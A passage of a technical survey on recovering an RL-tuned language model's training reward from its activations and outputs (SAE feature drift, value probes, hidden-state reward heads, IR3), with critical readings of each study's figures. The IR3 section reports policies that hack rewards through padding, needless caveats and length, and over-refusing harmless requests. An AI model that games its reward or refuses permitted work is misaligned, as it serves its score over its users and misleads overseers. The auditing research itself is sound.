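Fixed-SAE Track, the method that Du and colleagues propose, follows the same features through training. They tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and saved it every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600, which gave 13 checkpoints. They pooled the activations from all 13, trained one SAE on the pool, froze it, and used it to encode every checkpoint. Feature 4974 is therefore the same direction at step 600 as at step 0. The drift of feature f is

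Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0),

where ā_f(t) is its average strength over a set of prompts at checkpoint t, and T is the last checkpoint. Du and colleagues measure this strength at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so every checkpoint reads the same text.

The model earned the reward when its answer to a mathematics problem was both numerically correct and wrapped in an answer tag or a box. The reward did not use human feedback. As with the word table, the experimenters know exactly what the reward is. It also has two parts, correctness and wrapping, so we can check whether the drift reveals both.

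Mostly it reveals formatting. Of 12,288 features, about ten changed substantially. The ones that grew respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of typeset formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. The ones that shrank respond to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. The change was also concentrated near the output. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, out of 28 layers. (Another table in the appendix gives feature 4974 a drift of 0.47, so the two tables can't be using the same scale.)

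Du and colleagues tested whether these features caused the improvement by adding the amplified features' directions to the base model's activations at layer 27. Strict accuracy requires the correct answer in the wrapper that the reward required, while lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
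| Steered at strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered at strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The fractions fit a test of 120 problems, on which the steered model would have got 23 strictly right and the trained model 21. Du and colleagues write in the abstract that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain, but these figures give 114%. A steering strength of 10 was the best of the four they list, so some of the excess may be luck. Random directions had no comparable peak. Steering seems to reproduce most of this short training run's effect on the score, largely by making the model wrap its answers.

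Correctness was harder to trace. Du and colleagues selected a set of arithmetic features using four criteria, only one of which was growth during training. Removing these features from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K's school-level word problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by only 0.008. But holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the base model recovered only 0.06 of the roughly 0.34 gained through training. The trained model depends on these features, but comparing it with the base model would not have identified them as what the reward was for.

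The base model already had most of the skill. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 samples. But longer training did improve accuracy. After 2,000 more steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached a lenient accuracy of 0.408, up from 0.300 for the base model used in that comparison.

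It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning can create a feature that the base model lacks. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark for this, with features known by construction, but report no results from it. Their pooled SAE isn't well suited to finding new features in a real model. It leaves more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and if each checkpoint contributed equally to the pool, a feature that emerged only at the last checkpoint would occur in only a thirteenth of it. The unexplained share rose from 52.1% to 53.9% during training. They take this small rise as a sign that the dictionary still fits, which is reasonable, but a new feature missing from the dictionary would cause the same kind of rise.

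### The easiest part of the reward

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the share of answers with a wrapper. By this formula, a base model that always used the wrapper but got no better at mathematics would raise its strict accuracy from 0.025 to 0.275. One that got every answer right but used the wrapper no more often would reach only 0.092. Always using a wrapper is also a single habit that works on every problem, while getting more answers right takes different work on different problems. So the change in features mostly shows how the model could gain reward easily. Correctness was just as necessary for the reward, but much less visible in the change.

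The same thing should happen with a word table. If a word appears in a share p of reviews and adds r points, the average reward rises at a rate r · p · (1 − p) as training increases the word's log-odds. Suppose "funny" adds 1.9 points and appears in one review in ten, while "masterpiece" adds 3.1 and appears in one in 200. The rates are 0.171 for "funny" and 0.015 for "masterpiece", so early training pushes "funny" up about eleven times as hard even though it adds fewer points. An experimenter who ranked features by how much they had grown would get the table's order wrong.

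Some parts of a reward leave little or no difference between the tuned model and the base model. A reward for grammatical sentences would hardly change a model that already writes them, and a penalty for something the model never does would have no effect. Comparing the two models can therefore support the claim that the reward favoured paragraph breaks, or something that goes with them, but it can't establish everything the reward contained.

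The same features can shift without any reward, so even that claim needs care. Du and colleagues gave the base model a few worked examples in its prompt, and the resulting shift in features correlated at 0.46 with the shift from reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, almost as high as the trained model's 0.760.

Formatting changes are also easy to find without looking inside a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using SAE features and, separately, a language model's descriptions of the differences. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a manual check confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Comparing activations is worth the extra work only if it finds something that reading the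 responses would miss.

### Correlation over 13 checkpoints

Du and colleagues also looked for features whose average strength rose or fell with the training reward. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two across the 13 checkpoints and kept features with a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. A feature for paragraph breaks reached 0.93, and two for the boundaries between reasoning steps reached 0.92 and 0.84.

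These high correlations are weak evidence that a feature represents reward. If the reward rises at every checkpoint, anything else that rises at every checkpoint, including the number of training steps, has a Spearman correlation of 1 with it. The correlation doesn't distinguish a feature that computes the reward from one that makes the policy earn it, or from one that grows as a side effect of training.

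There are also many features and few checkpoints. If the features varied independently from one checkpoint to the next, about one in a thousand would pass 0.8 by chance, or about a dozen of the 12,288. Real features change gradually, so one that drifted at random would pass much more often. Du and colleagues also report that about 86% of all feature growth happened in the first 50 steps. If the same is true of the features they selected, twelve of the 13 points differ only by small later changes, and the correlation gives their order as much weight as the initial jump.

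Correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints would remove the shared trend, but the result would be noisy with only twelve changes. Better evidence would come from testing whether, at a single checkpoint, the feature is stronger on the higher-scoring of two responses to the same prompt.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In an older study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) less toxic and traced the effect through the network. They first trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the untuned model's last layer, with 94% accuracy. They then looked for MLP neurons that write in the probe's direction. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. The output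 vectors closest to the probe's direction promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer reduced the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO reduced the score to 0.208 but barely changed those output vectors. Every parameter in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a consistent offset in the residual stream. This offset moved the toxic neurons' input away from their key vectors, so these neurons became less active. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the key vectors ten times as long, toxicity returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

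Lengthening the key vectors shows that the toxic neurons still work, but it doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by setting the 256 most toxic neurons in an untuned model to their average activity after DPO and leaving the rest unchanged. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

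The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced the toxic signal, and the others increased it. Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts that reduced it into the untuned models, which gave between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. The effect was larger than DPO's in two of the four models, which isn't surprising, since they had left out the shifts that increased the toxic signal.

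Many small changes in neurons can add up to a large change along one direction, as with the offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2. An SAE feature is a direction, so a change spread over all the neurons can be consistent with Du and colleagues' finding of about ten features.

The toxicity result is less general than it looks because of how the training data was made. Lee and colleagues steered GPT-2 with their toxicity probe to produce the rejected responses for DPO, and Yang and colleagues reused the pairs. The preferences therefore followed a direction that GPT-2 already had, so tuning was likely from the start to work through existing features. A reward for something the base model did not yet represent would be a harder case.

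## Reading the policy's prediction of its own reward

The methods covered so far look for a score of text that the policy has already read. A policy might also carry a forecast of the score it is going to get. Reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. The reward r(x, y) is the score of a finished response, while the value of an unfinished one is the average reward the policy would earn by carrying on from there:

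V(s) = E[r(x, y) | the text so far is s, and the policy writes the rest].

Value equals reward once the response is finished, but before then it also depends on how likely the policy is to pick each remaining word. Suppose a film-review policy has written "A true" and has one word left. If it picks "masterpiece" (3.1 points) half the time and an unscored word otherwise, the value of "A true" is 1.55 points. If it picks "masterpiece" one time in ten, the value is 0.31 points, even though the word table is the same.

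A capable policy could estimate its value without being able to compute its reward. For example, a model may recognise that it usually solves a certain type of geometry problem, yet be unable to check any particular answer. Conversely, a reward model can score finished text without being able to predict that score partway through. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models from seven language models. Given two whole responses, they picked the preferred one 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they did so 48% to 60% of the time, and most were close to chance. Adding two loss terms, which pull the score at each token towards the final score and towards the score at the next token, raised the halfway accuracy to as much as 89% and hardly changed the accuracy on whole responses.

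PPO trains a separate value network to predict reward, but nothing in the tuning objective requires the policy itself to do so. If the policy's activations still contain a prediction, it may be there because it helps the policy generate text, or because the base model already had it.

### Temporal-difference errors

The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change in value from one step to the next:

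δ = V(text after the step) − V(text before the step).

At the last step, the actual reward replaces the first term. For example, a policy solving a mathematics problem might receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Step | Value before | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
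| Gives a wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 (the reward) | −0.1 |

Most of the negative error occurs at the slip, even though the reward arrived only at the end. The three errors add up to −0.6, which is the reward minus the value at the start. The sum equals this difference for any response because the values in between cancel.

The TD error is the reward after potential shaping, with V as the function Φ. Anyone who could read accurate TD errors from a policy at every step could therefore add them up to get the training reward, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The sum would recover as much of the reward as the implicit reward can, and computing it wouldn't require knowing β or assuming that tuning reached its optimum.

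### A value probe for mathematics

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a prediction of reward inside models that write out solutions to problems. Most of their experiments used versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 that other groups had tuned by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

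Their value probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It reads the residual stream at one layer and outputs a single number. They train it on the model's own solutions by minimising the sum of δ² over all tokens, where

δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and δ_T = r − V(s_T) at the last token.

The discount γ is 0.99999, so it has almost no effect. Training moves the last prediction toward the reward and each earlier prediction toward the one after it. Nikulkov points out that if training with a loss of this form adjusts both predictions in each difference, each prediction settles halfway between the one before it and the expected next one. The later prediction therefore has to be held fixed as a target.

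To test the probe, Xu and colleagues apply it at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compute the AUC of its output against whether the model's answer is correct. They then prune the probe by ranking the coordinates of the residual stream by the total size of the probe's weights on them, deleting the lowest-ranked and measuring the AUC again without retraining. The AUC stays roughly level, and sometimes rises a little, as they delete up to 99% of the coordinates. They conclude that under 1% of the coordinates are enough for the prediction, and call these "value neurons". The same pattern appears in Llama, Phi and Gemma models, and on science questions, coding and instruction-following as well as mathematics.

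The pruning curves show that a few coordinates are enough for this probe, not that the other 99% lack the information. The slight rise is probably a sign of overfitting, since the probe for the seven-billion-parameter model has about 3.7 million weights and the MATH500 benchmark provides only 400 training problems.

The forecast is only modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged an AUC of 0.67, against 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole activation vector and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. Question length alone, which requires no access to the model, reached 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The 0.67 also comes from the best pruning ratio in each case. With 100 validation problems in MATH500, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, so several of these differences are too small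 to be conclusive. The probe does better once the model has finished writing, with AUCs mostly above 0.8.

A more serious difficulty for recovering a reward is that a probe at the end of the prompt can't learn which answers the reward favoured. The value at that point is the same whichever response follows, so the probe can only learn which questions are easy.

### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo uses these coordinates by setting the top 1% (about 36 of each layer's 3,584) to zero in one layer at a time. Without ablation, the model solves 75.2% of MATH500.

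| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

This is a large effect for so few numbers, and zeroing other conspicuous coordinates in layer 2 did less damage. When Xu and colleagues zeroed coordinates with extremely large activations, the model lost at most 1.4 points on any of three benchmarks. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a handful of coordinates that dominate similarity measures between activation vectors, lowered its MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

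The same ablation in layer 2 lowered the score by 40.2 points on GSM8K but by only 16.0 on the ARC science questions. This may be because the value neurons matter most for mathematical reasoning, or simply because the answers to the science questions are shorter. If the ablation had only a 0.3% chance of spoiling each token, it would ruin 26% of 100-token answers and 59% of 300-token answers. A long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying a passage, would be a useful control.

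Even if the damage is specific to reasoning, the ablation doesn't show that the model was relying on a value estimate. Because of superposition, zeroing a coordinate disturbs many properties, and the coordinates that best predict success may well carry the content of the problem. Removing only the probe's direction would be a much better test, as would steering. If raising the forecast made the model stop checking its work, for example, that would show that the forecast itself affects the model's behavior.

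Xu and colleagues call the interventions "preliminary insights" and leave two possible confounds for future work. The probe might pick different coordinates if the model answered the same problems again, and large activations might still explain part of the effect. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

### Neurons that follow surprises

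A forecast made at the prompt does not cover individual steps, so the paper's work on prediction errors is more relevant to recovering the reward. In neuroscience, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues use the term "dopamine neurons" for coordinates whose activity follows the TD error. They add that the analogy is about computational role and does not establish a biological correspondence.

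The first version of the paper selected 50 coordinates per layer that were high when the model unexpectedly succeeded and low when it unexpectedly failed. Its main example is coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. This coordinate peaks when the model finds the key step of a problem it seemed likely to get wrong, and dips when the model makes a mistake on one it seemed likely to get right. Because the coordinate was chosen for this behaviour, the plots of its activation illustrate the behaviour more than they test it, although the same coordinate was also selected on a second set of problems.

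The current version has a more systematic test. Xu and colleagues estimate the TD error of each paragraph by sampling, train a second small probe to predict it, and prune that probe in the same way. Its predictions again survive heavy pruning, but they are not very accurate. On the 7-billion-parameter model, their Spearman correlation with the estimated errors averages 0.28 over all layers when only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 are counted. That cutoff gave the highest correlation of the four they tried; with a cutoff of 0.1, the average is 0.15. The paper uses "closely track" to describe its plotted examples, which is too strong a description of the average, though individual layers may do better.

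The probe's signal is weak, but it can still help select better continuations. At each paragraph break, the model generated four candidates, and the probe from the best layer was used to choose one. Average accuracy on MATH500 over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random, 67.3% for using the model's own estimate of which candidate was correct, and 63.5% for using the implicit reward.

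Xu and colleagues also tried to show that the value neurons drive the dopamine neurons. When they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, the peaks and dips of coordinate 1517 moved, while zeroing a random 20% left them mostly in place. In the smaller model, zeroing 1% of one layer had destroyed most of its mathematical ability, so zeroing 20% would probably disrupt nearly everything the later layers encode.

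### Small reward heads on the policy's hidden states

Other groups read reward from a policy's activations (its "hidden states") to save the compute a second large network would need. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) replaces PPO's value network with a linear probe on the policy. The probe's inputs are the hidden states near the end of the prompt and near the end of the model's reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. Its target is the average reward of *other* responses to the same prompt, so it can't do well merely by checking the answer in the current response.

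On four models with up to 120 billion parameters and on tasks from mathematics to tool use, the probe was competitive with a separately trained value network as large as the policy, and often more accurate. The probe had an advantage because its input included a sample response, while the value network received only the prompt. Still, it predicted reward without a second model, using only a linear function of activations that the policy computes anyway. As with the value neurons, though, the target is a prompt's average reward, and the rewards are checkable.

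Scoring individual responses is closer to the problem of recovering a reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a head called SWIFT that computes two numbers from each token's hidden states, a reward rₜ and a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The score of the response is the weighted average

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ.

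The model writes several solutions and SWIFT picks the one with the highest score. SWIFT's head has about 270,000 parameters for an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Averaged over three models and three candidate counts, SWIFT's choices were right 57.5% of the time on the MATH benchmark, compared with 52.9% for the best of six full-size reward models. On the easier GSM8K, the figures were 89.0% and 85.4%.

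SWIFT was trained on 6,000 problems per dataset, with solutions generated by the model it was judging. The six reward models had no such training, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of them on the same kind of data. It scored 51.1% on MATH and 88.4% on GSM8K, which left SWIFT with a large advantage on MATH but almost none on GSM8K.

Far less work uses preference scores as the target. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, come closest to RLHF as developers practise it. They compared the policy's hidden states for pairs of responses. Responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also had closer scores from the reward model. Huang and colleagues take this as strong confirmation that the hidden states can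 help a reward model keep up with a changing policy.

This correlation is weaker evidence that the policy absorbed the reward. Similar texts tend to get similar hidden states from any language model and similar scores from any sensible reward model, so the correlation would probably appear with the base model too. Huang and colleagues then add a component that feeds the policy's last-layer states into a full reward model, and update it during tuning on pairs that the reward model itself ranked. This improved the tuned model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary tuning. The full reward model stays in place throughout, so the gain doesn't show how well the policy's hidden states would predict preference scores on their own.

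*SparseRM* (2025) trains a stand-alone head, a single layer on SAE features of the chat model Gemma-2-9B-it. With 1,000 labelled examples, the head was more accurate than all the other reward models tested on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and beat most of them on two safety datasets. The other models also had only 1,000 examples, which is very little for fine-tuning a large network, so the ranking is better evidence that the head learns well from scarce data than that it matches a fully trained reward model. The head also learned the preferences from its own labels, so its success shows that they can be predicted from Gemma's features, which could also be true of a model never tuned on those preferences.

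A head that predicts success may also make a poor reward. The forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* describes a small trial in which a direction in Qwen3.5-4B's activations correlated with correctness at 0.51. Using that direction as a reward in further tuning harmed the model, which scored 11 points lower than a version that used SAE features in the reward. The size of the gap is uncertain because each version had only one short run and the test had 100 questions.

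### Foresight or an absorbed reward

Correctness is an awkward reward for this question because a model may represent it even without being tuned on it. Predicting success requires some knowledge of mathematics and of which problems the model tends to solve, and the model could learn both in pretraining. A human-approval score has its own biases, such as favoring long answers, which a model is less likely to have learned before tuning.

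Several findings suggest foresight. Xu and colleagues found value neurons for coding and instruction-following in a model tuned on mathematics. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) found SAE features in Llama 3 70B that match TD errors while the model does reinforcement learning tasks given in its prompt. Manipulating those features changed the model's behaviour. The rewards in those tasks existed only in the prompt, so the features could not have come from earlier tuning on them.

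The most direct evidence comes from an appendix in which Xu and colleagues train value probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models that other groups tuned from it with different reinforcement learning recipes. They measure the overlap between two models as the number of value neurons both have divided by the number that either has. The last column converts this to the share of each model's value neurons that the other also has.

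| Models compared, top 1% of coordinates | Overlap | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.283 | 44% |
| Base and PPO-Zero | 0.290 | 45% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.236 | 38% |
| Two random sets | 0.005 | 1% |

The base model evidently had much of this before tuning. Tuning may not account for all of the other 55%, because two probes trained on the same model would also disagree somewhat. Without measuring that disagreement, we can't tell how much of the 55% is noise. The overlap also doesn't show whether the tuned models' forecasts are any better, since a probe can read the same coordinates in two models and predict well in only one of them.

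To distinguish foresight from an absorbed reward, researchers would have to compare how well the same probe predicts the same scores from the activations of the base model and the tuned model. The texts should be finished responses that neither model wrote. Value equals reward at the end of a response, so information about how the tuned model usually continues a response would not improve the prediction. The target should be the preference score used in tuning, compared only between responses to the same prompt. If the base model's activations predict the score equally well, the probe has found nothing that tuning added. If the tuned model's activations predict it better, the researchers should repeat the comparison with a reward not used in tuning, in case tuning made all judgments of quality easier to decode.

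## Rebuilding the reward from the policy's outputs as a check

A tuned model's responses reveal a lot about its reward. If a film-review policy writes "masterpiece" three times as often as its base model and "boring" half as often, a reader can guess which word scored higher without examining either network's activations. Reading activations takes much more work, so it should at least match the accuracy of such guesses or reveal something the responses don't.

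For the word table, the comparison would be easy. An experimenter could pair each completion from the tuned model with a base-model completion of the same opening, then fit a logistic regression that uses word counts to predict which of the two came from the tuned model. If tuning reached its optimum with β = 0.5, each word's weight should be its VADER score divided by 2.5, or about 1.24 for "masterpiece" and 0.76 for "funny". Marks and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so we can't tell whether their probe, with taus below 0.1, did any better than this regression would.

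### Picking out the tuned model's response

Word counts are too crude to model a chat assistant's reward, which depends on much more than vocabulary. In IR3, Beigi and colleagues use a neural network instead. They assume that an auditor can sample responses from the tuned policy and the base model but has no access to the reward model or the training logs.

For each prompt x, they draw one response y⁺ from the policy and K responses y₁, …, y_K from the base model. They then train a network R, which gives each response a single score, to pick out the policy's response. The loss is

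−log [ e^(R(x, y⁺)) / ( e^(R(x, y⁺)) + Σⱼ e^(R(x, yⱼ)) ) ].

With K = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use to fit reward models, except that the "preferred" response is the one the policy generated. By default, Beigi and colleagues use K = 4, 50,000 contrastive pairs and a network of 98 million parameters.

To see what the network learns, shuffle the K + 1 responses and ask how likely it is that the policy wrote yᵢ. If it did, the probability of drawing this set is π(yᵢ|x) times the base model's probability for each of the other responses. We can rewrite this as

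[π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x)] × (the base model's probabilities for all K + 1 responses, multiplied together).

The second factor is the same whichever response came from the policy, so it cancels when we compare the candidates:

P(the policy wrote yᵢ) = w(yᵢ) / Σⱼ w(yⱼ), where w(y) = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x).

No guesser can achieve a lower average loss than one that uses these probabilities. The network matches them when

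R(x, y) = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x).

This is the implicit reward divided by β, plus a prompt constant c(x) that the loss leaves free.

Beigi and colleagues derive the cancellation for a policy at the optimum of the tuning objective, but the argument above holds for any two models. The network therefore learns the implicit reward even when it differs from the training reward. In the earlier three-response example, A's reward is one point higher than B's, but the half-trained policy's log ratios for them differ by only 0.49. More data would bring the estimate of a network trained on that policy closer to 0.49, not to one.

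Anyone who can read a policy's activations can also read its output probabilities, so if they also have the base model's weights, they can compute the log ratio exactly instead of estimating it. IR3 is more useful to someone who has only samples, or who wants a separate network to analyse. The estimate can also miss things that the exact ratio includes. Suppose the tuned model opens nearly every answer with "Certainly!" and the base model never does. The network can then reach a very small loss using only the first word, which leaves little pressure to learn anything else that raised the reward.

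### Breaking the reconstructed score into features

Beigi and colleagues next train an SAE on the network R, and not on the policy. The last step in R is a weighted sum, R = w·h + b, where h is the network's last hidden vector. The SAE rebuilds h from a few features, and an extra term in its loss penalises reconstruction errors that would change the score. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the score splits into

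R ≈ Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + constant, with ωᵢ = w·dᵢ.

Here is an invented breakdown for one film review.

| Feature | Coefficient ω | Strength f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the film | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Strings of adjectives | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Complaints | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With a constant of 0.5, the review scores 2.5, and 0.9 of that comes from piling up adjectives. Each feature has a definite effect on the score, as people hoped a policy's features would, but these features describe how a new network distinguishes two models' outputs. They are evidence that the tuned model strings adjectives together more often than its base does, but they don't show how the policy represents adjectives or whether it represents a score.

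The breakdown alone doesn't separate good reasons for a high score from bad ones. To find reward hacking, meaning responses that earn a high score without being good, Beigi and colleagues need 100 to 500 labelled examples of it. They compute each feature's average contribution on those examples, subtract its usual average and divide by its usual standard deviation. They flag a feature if its average contribution on the examples is positive and the result is above 2. If strings of adjectives contribute 0.9 on hacked reviews but usually 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the result is 2.3 and the feature is flagged. Praise contributes more on those reviews, 1.6, but if it usually contributes 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is 0.4 and it isn't flagged.

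On a dataset where the reward favoured long answers, IR3 flagged 22 features, in groups such as restating the question, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The flagged part of the score detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple length heuristic. The labelled examples had already narrowed the search, although Beigi and colleagues write that IR3 found these patterns without being told what to look for. They acknowledge that collecting such examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like, which limits the method's use on problems nobody has anticipated.

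They also propose four repairs: tuning again on the unflagged part of the score, subtracting a penalty for the flagged part, capping the flagged part, and fine-tuning the policy on its own cleanest responses. The penalty cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

### Agreement with five known reward models

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with each of five existing reward models and compared the recovered scores with the originals. They also tuned new policies on the recovered scores and asked GPT-4 to choose between each new policy's response and the original policy's. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4 had no preference.

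| Reward model | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | Top-tenth overlap | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

Among the studies covered here, these are the best figures for recovering a known preference reward from a tuned language model, but they are slightly worse than Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction. The claimed rank correlation is at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only Ultra-RM reaches that. The claimed win rates are within two points of 50%, which is true of three of the five. For ArmoRM-8B, even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 48.3%.

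The agreement figures are difficult to interpret because Beigi and colleagues don't specify which responses they cover. If half came from the tuned policy and half from the base model, a network could do well just by recognising which model wrote each response. Suppose the tuned response has the higher reward in 90% of mixed pairs. Scoring every tuned response 1 and every base response 0 would then give a pairwise accuracy of 70%, with ties counted as half right, even though these scores can't show which of two tuned responses is better. Accuracy among the tuned policy's own responses would be much more informative.

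The nine-tenths overlap in the top tenth is also strangely high. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.89, their top tenths overlap by only about two thirds. The recovery may be unusually good for the best responses, or the test set may contain a distinct group of responses that would rank at the top under any sensible score. The correlations may also pool different prompts, in which case they depend partly on c(x), which the training loss doesn't determine.

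The retraining results are also mixed. In one comparison, the base model's average training reward was 2.15, the original policy's was 4.55 and the retrained policy's was 4.41, so retraining recovered 94% of the gain. But the retrained policy's KL divergence from the original was 0.024, compared with 0.0458 for the base model, so retraining closed only about half the distance to the original policy. The policies may have found different ways to write high-scoring responses. The scale of the KL figures may also be wrong, because the appendix gives what seems to be the same measurement as 0.021 in one place and 0.21 in another. Tuning a second policy on the *original* reward would show how much two runs differ even when the reward is correct.

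Beigi and colleagues also used DPO to train a policy to prefer the original policy's responses to the base model's. The resulting policy came slightly closer to the original than IR3's did, with a divergence of 0.018 and a win rate of 49.6%. This isn't surprising, since both methods learn from the same contrast and DPO does so without a separate network. Ordinary imitation of the original policy's responses did much worse, with a win rate of 38.5%.

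Most of the contrast seems easy to learn. With one base response per prompt instead of four, the Spearman correlation was still 0.86, and with 16 it was 0.90. Reducing the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 5,000 lowered the correlation more, from 0.89 to 0.79. An activation method tested on the same policies and responses would have to reach about 0.87 to match the reward rebuilt from outputs alone.

### When labels choose the examples

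IR3 learns from whatever the two models write, whereas Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, selected examples by toxicity, the property the reward measured. They tuned Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to be less toxic, using PPO and a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated non-toxic outputs from the tuned model as good examples and toxic outputs from the earlier model as bad ones. To recover the reward, they trained a linear layer on a frozen language model's hidden states to score good examples above bad ones by a margin.

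On 500 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, the recovered rewards were 84.15% accurate for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Both were slightly more accurate than the reward that Joselowitz and colleagues had used in tuning. An accurate copy of the training reward should reproduce its mistakes, so the higher accuracy suggests that the labels influenced the recovered rewards directly, through the choice of examples.

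The difference between the two models supports the same conclusion. Tuning cut the smaller model's probability of toxic output on a set of provocative prompts from 12.38% to 6.71%. For the larger model, with 410 million parameters, the probability fell only from 23.65% to 22.16%, a reduction about as large as the spread between runs (1.16 points). The larger model's behaviour therefore contained little information about the reward, yet its recovered reward was more accurate, probably just because its hidden states were better for recognising toxicity.

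Joselowitz and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to about 50% for a 70-million-parameter model that they had tuned badly, and they propose using the method to diagnose such failures. The outputs evidently have some influence on the result. But the bad run produced examples that mixed toxic and non-toxic text, which also made the training labels less reliable. A better control would apply the same selection to two sets of samples from the untuned model. If that recovered a reward against toxicity just as well, the method wouldn't need the tuned policy.

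A preliminary experiment used 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}" and got a Kendall's tau of 0.40. This is well above the taus for the word-table probe, but the task was quite different. The true reward had essentially two values, one for toxic adjectives and one for the rest, so half of all pairs were tied. A perfect recovery would score either 0.5 or 0.71, depending on how ties are counted. Separating two groups of adjectives is also the part of the word-table task that Marks and colleagues' probe did well.

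The margin loss also barely constrains the size of the rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the recovered reward after each of 60 training rounds. Eight of the saved versions had similarly high F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) but assigned quite different values to the same kinds of text. Some gave large penalties for toxicity, and others gave large bonuses for its absence. This variation arose within a single training run on a single reward, so it more likely reflects what the loss fails to determine. Joselowitz and colleagues instead regard it as a strength, since the versions could reflect a range of human preferences. IR3's loss is stricter because it is lowest only when the gaps between scores equal the gaps between log ratios.

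### Reading a reward from the logits

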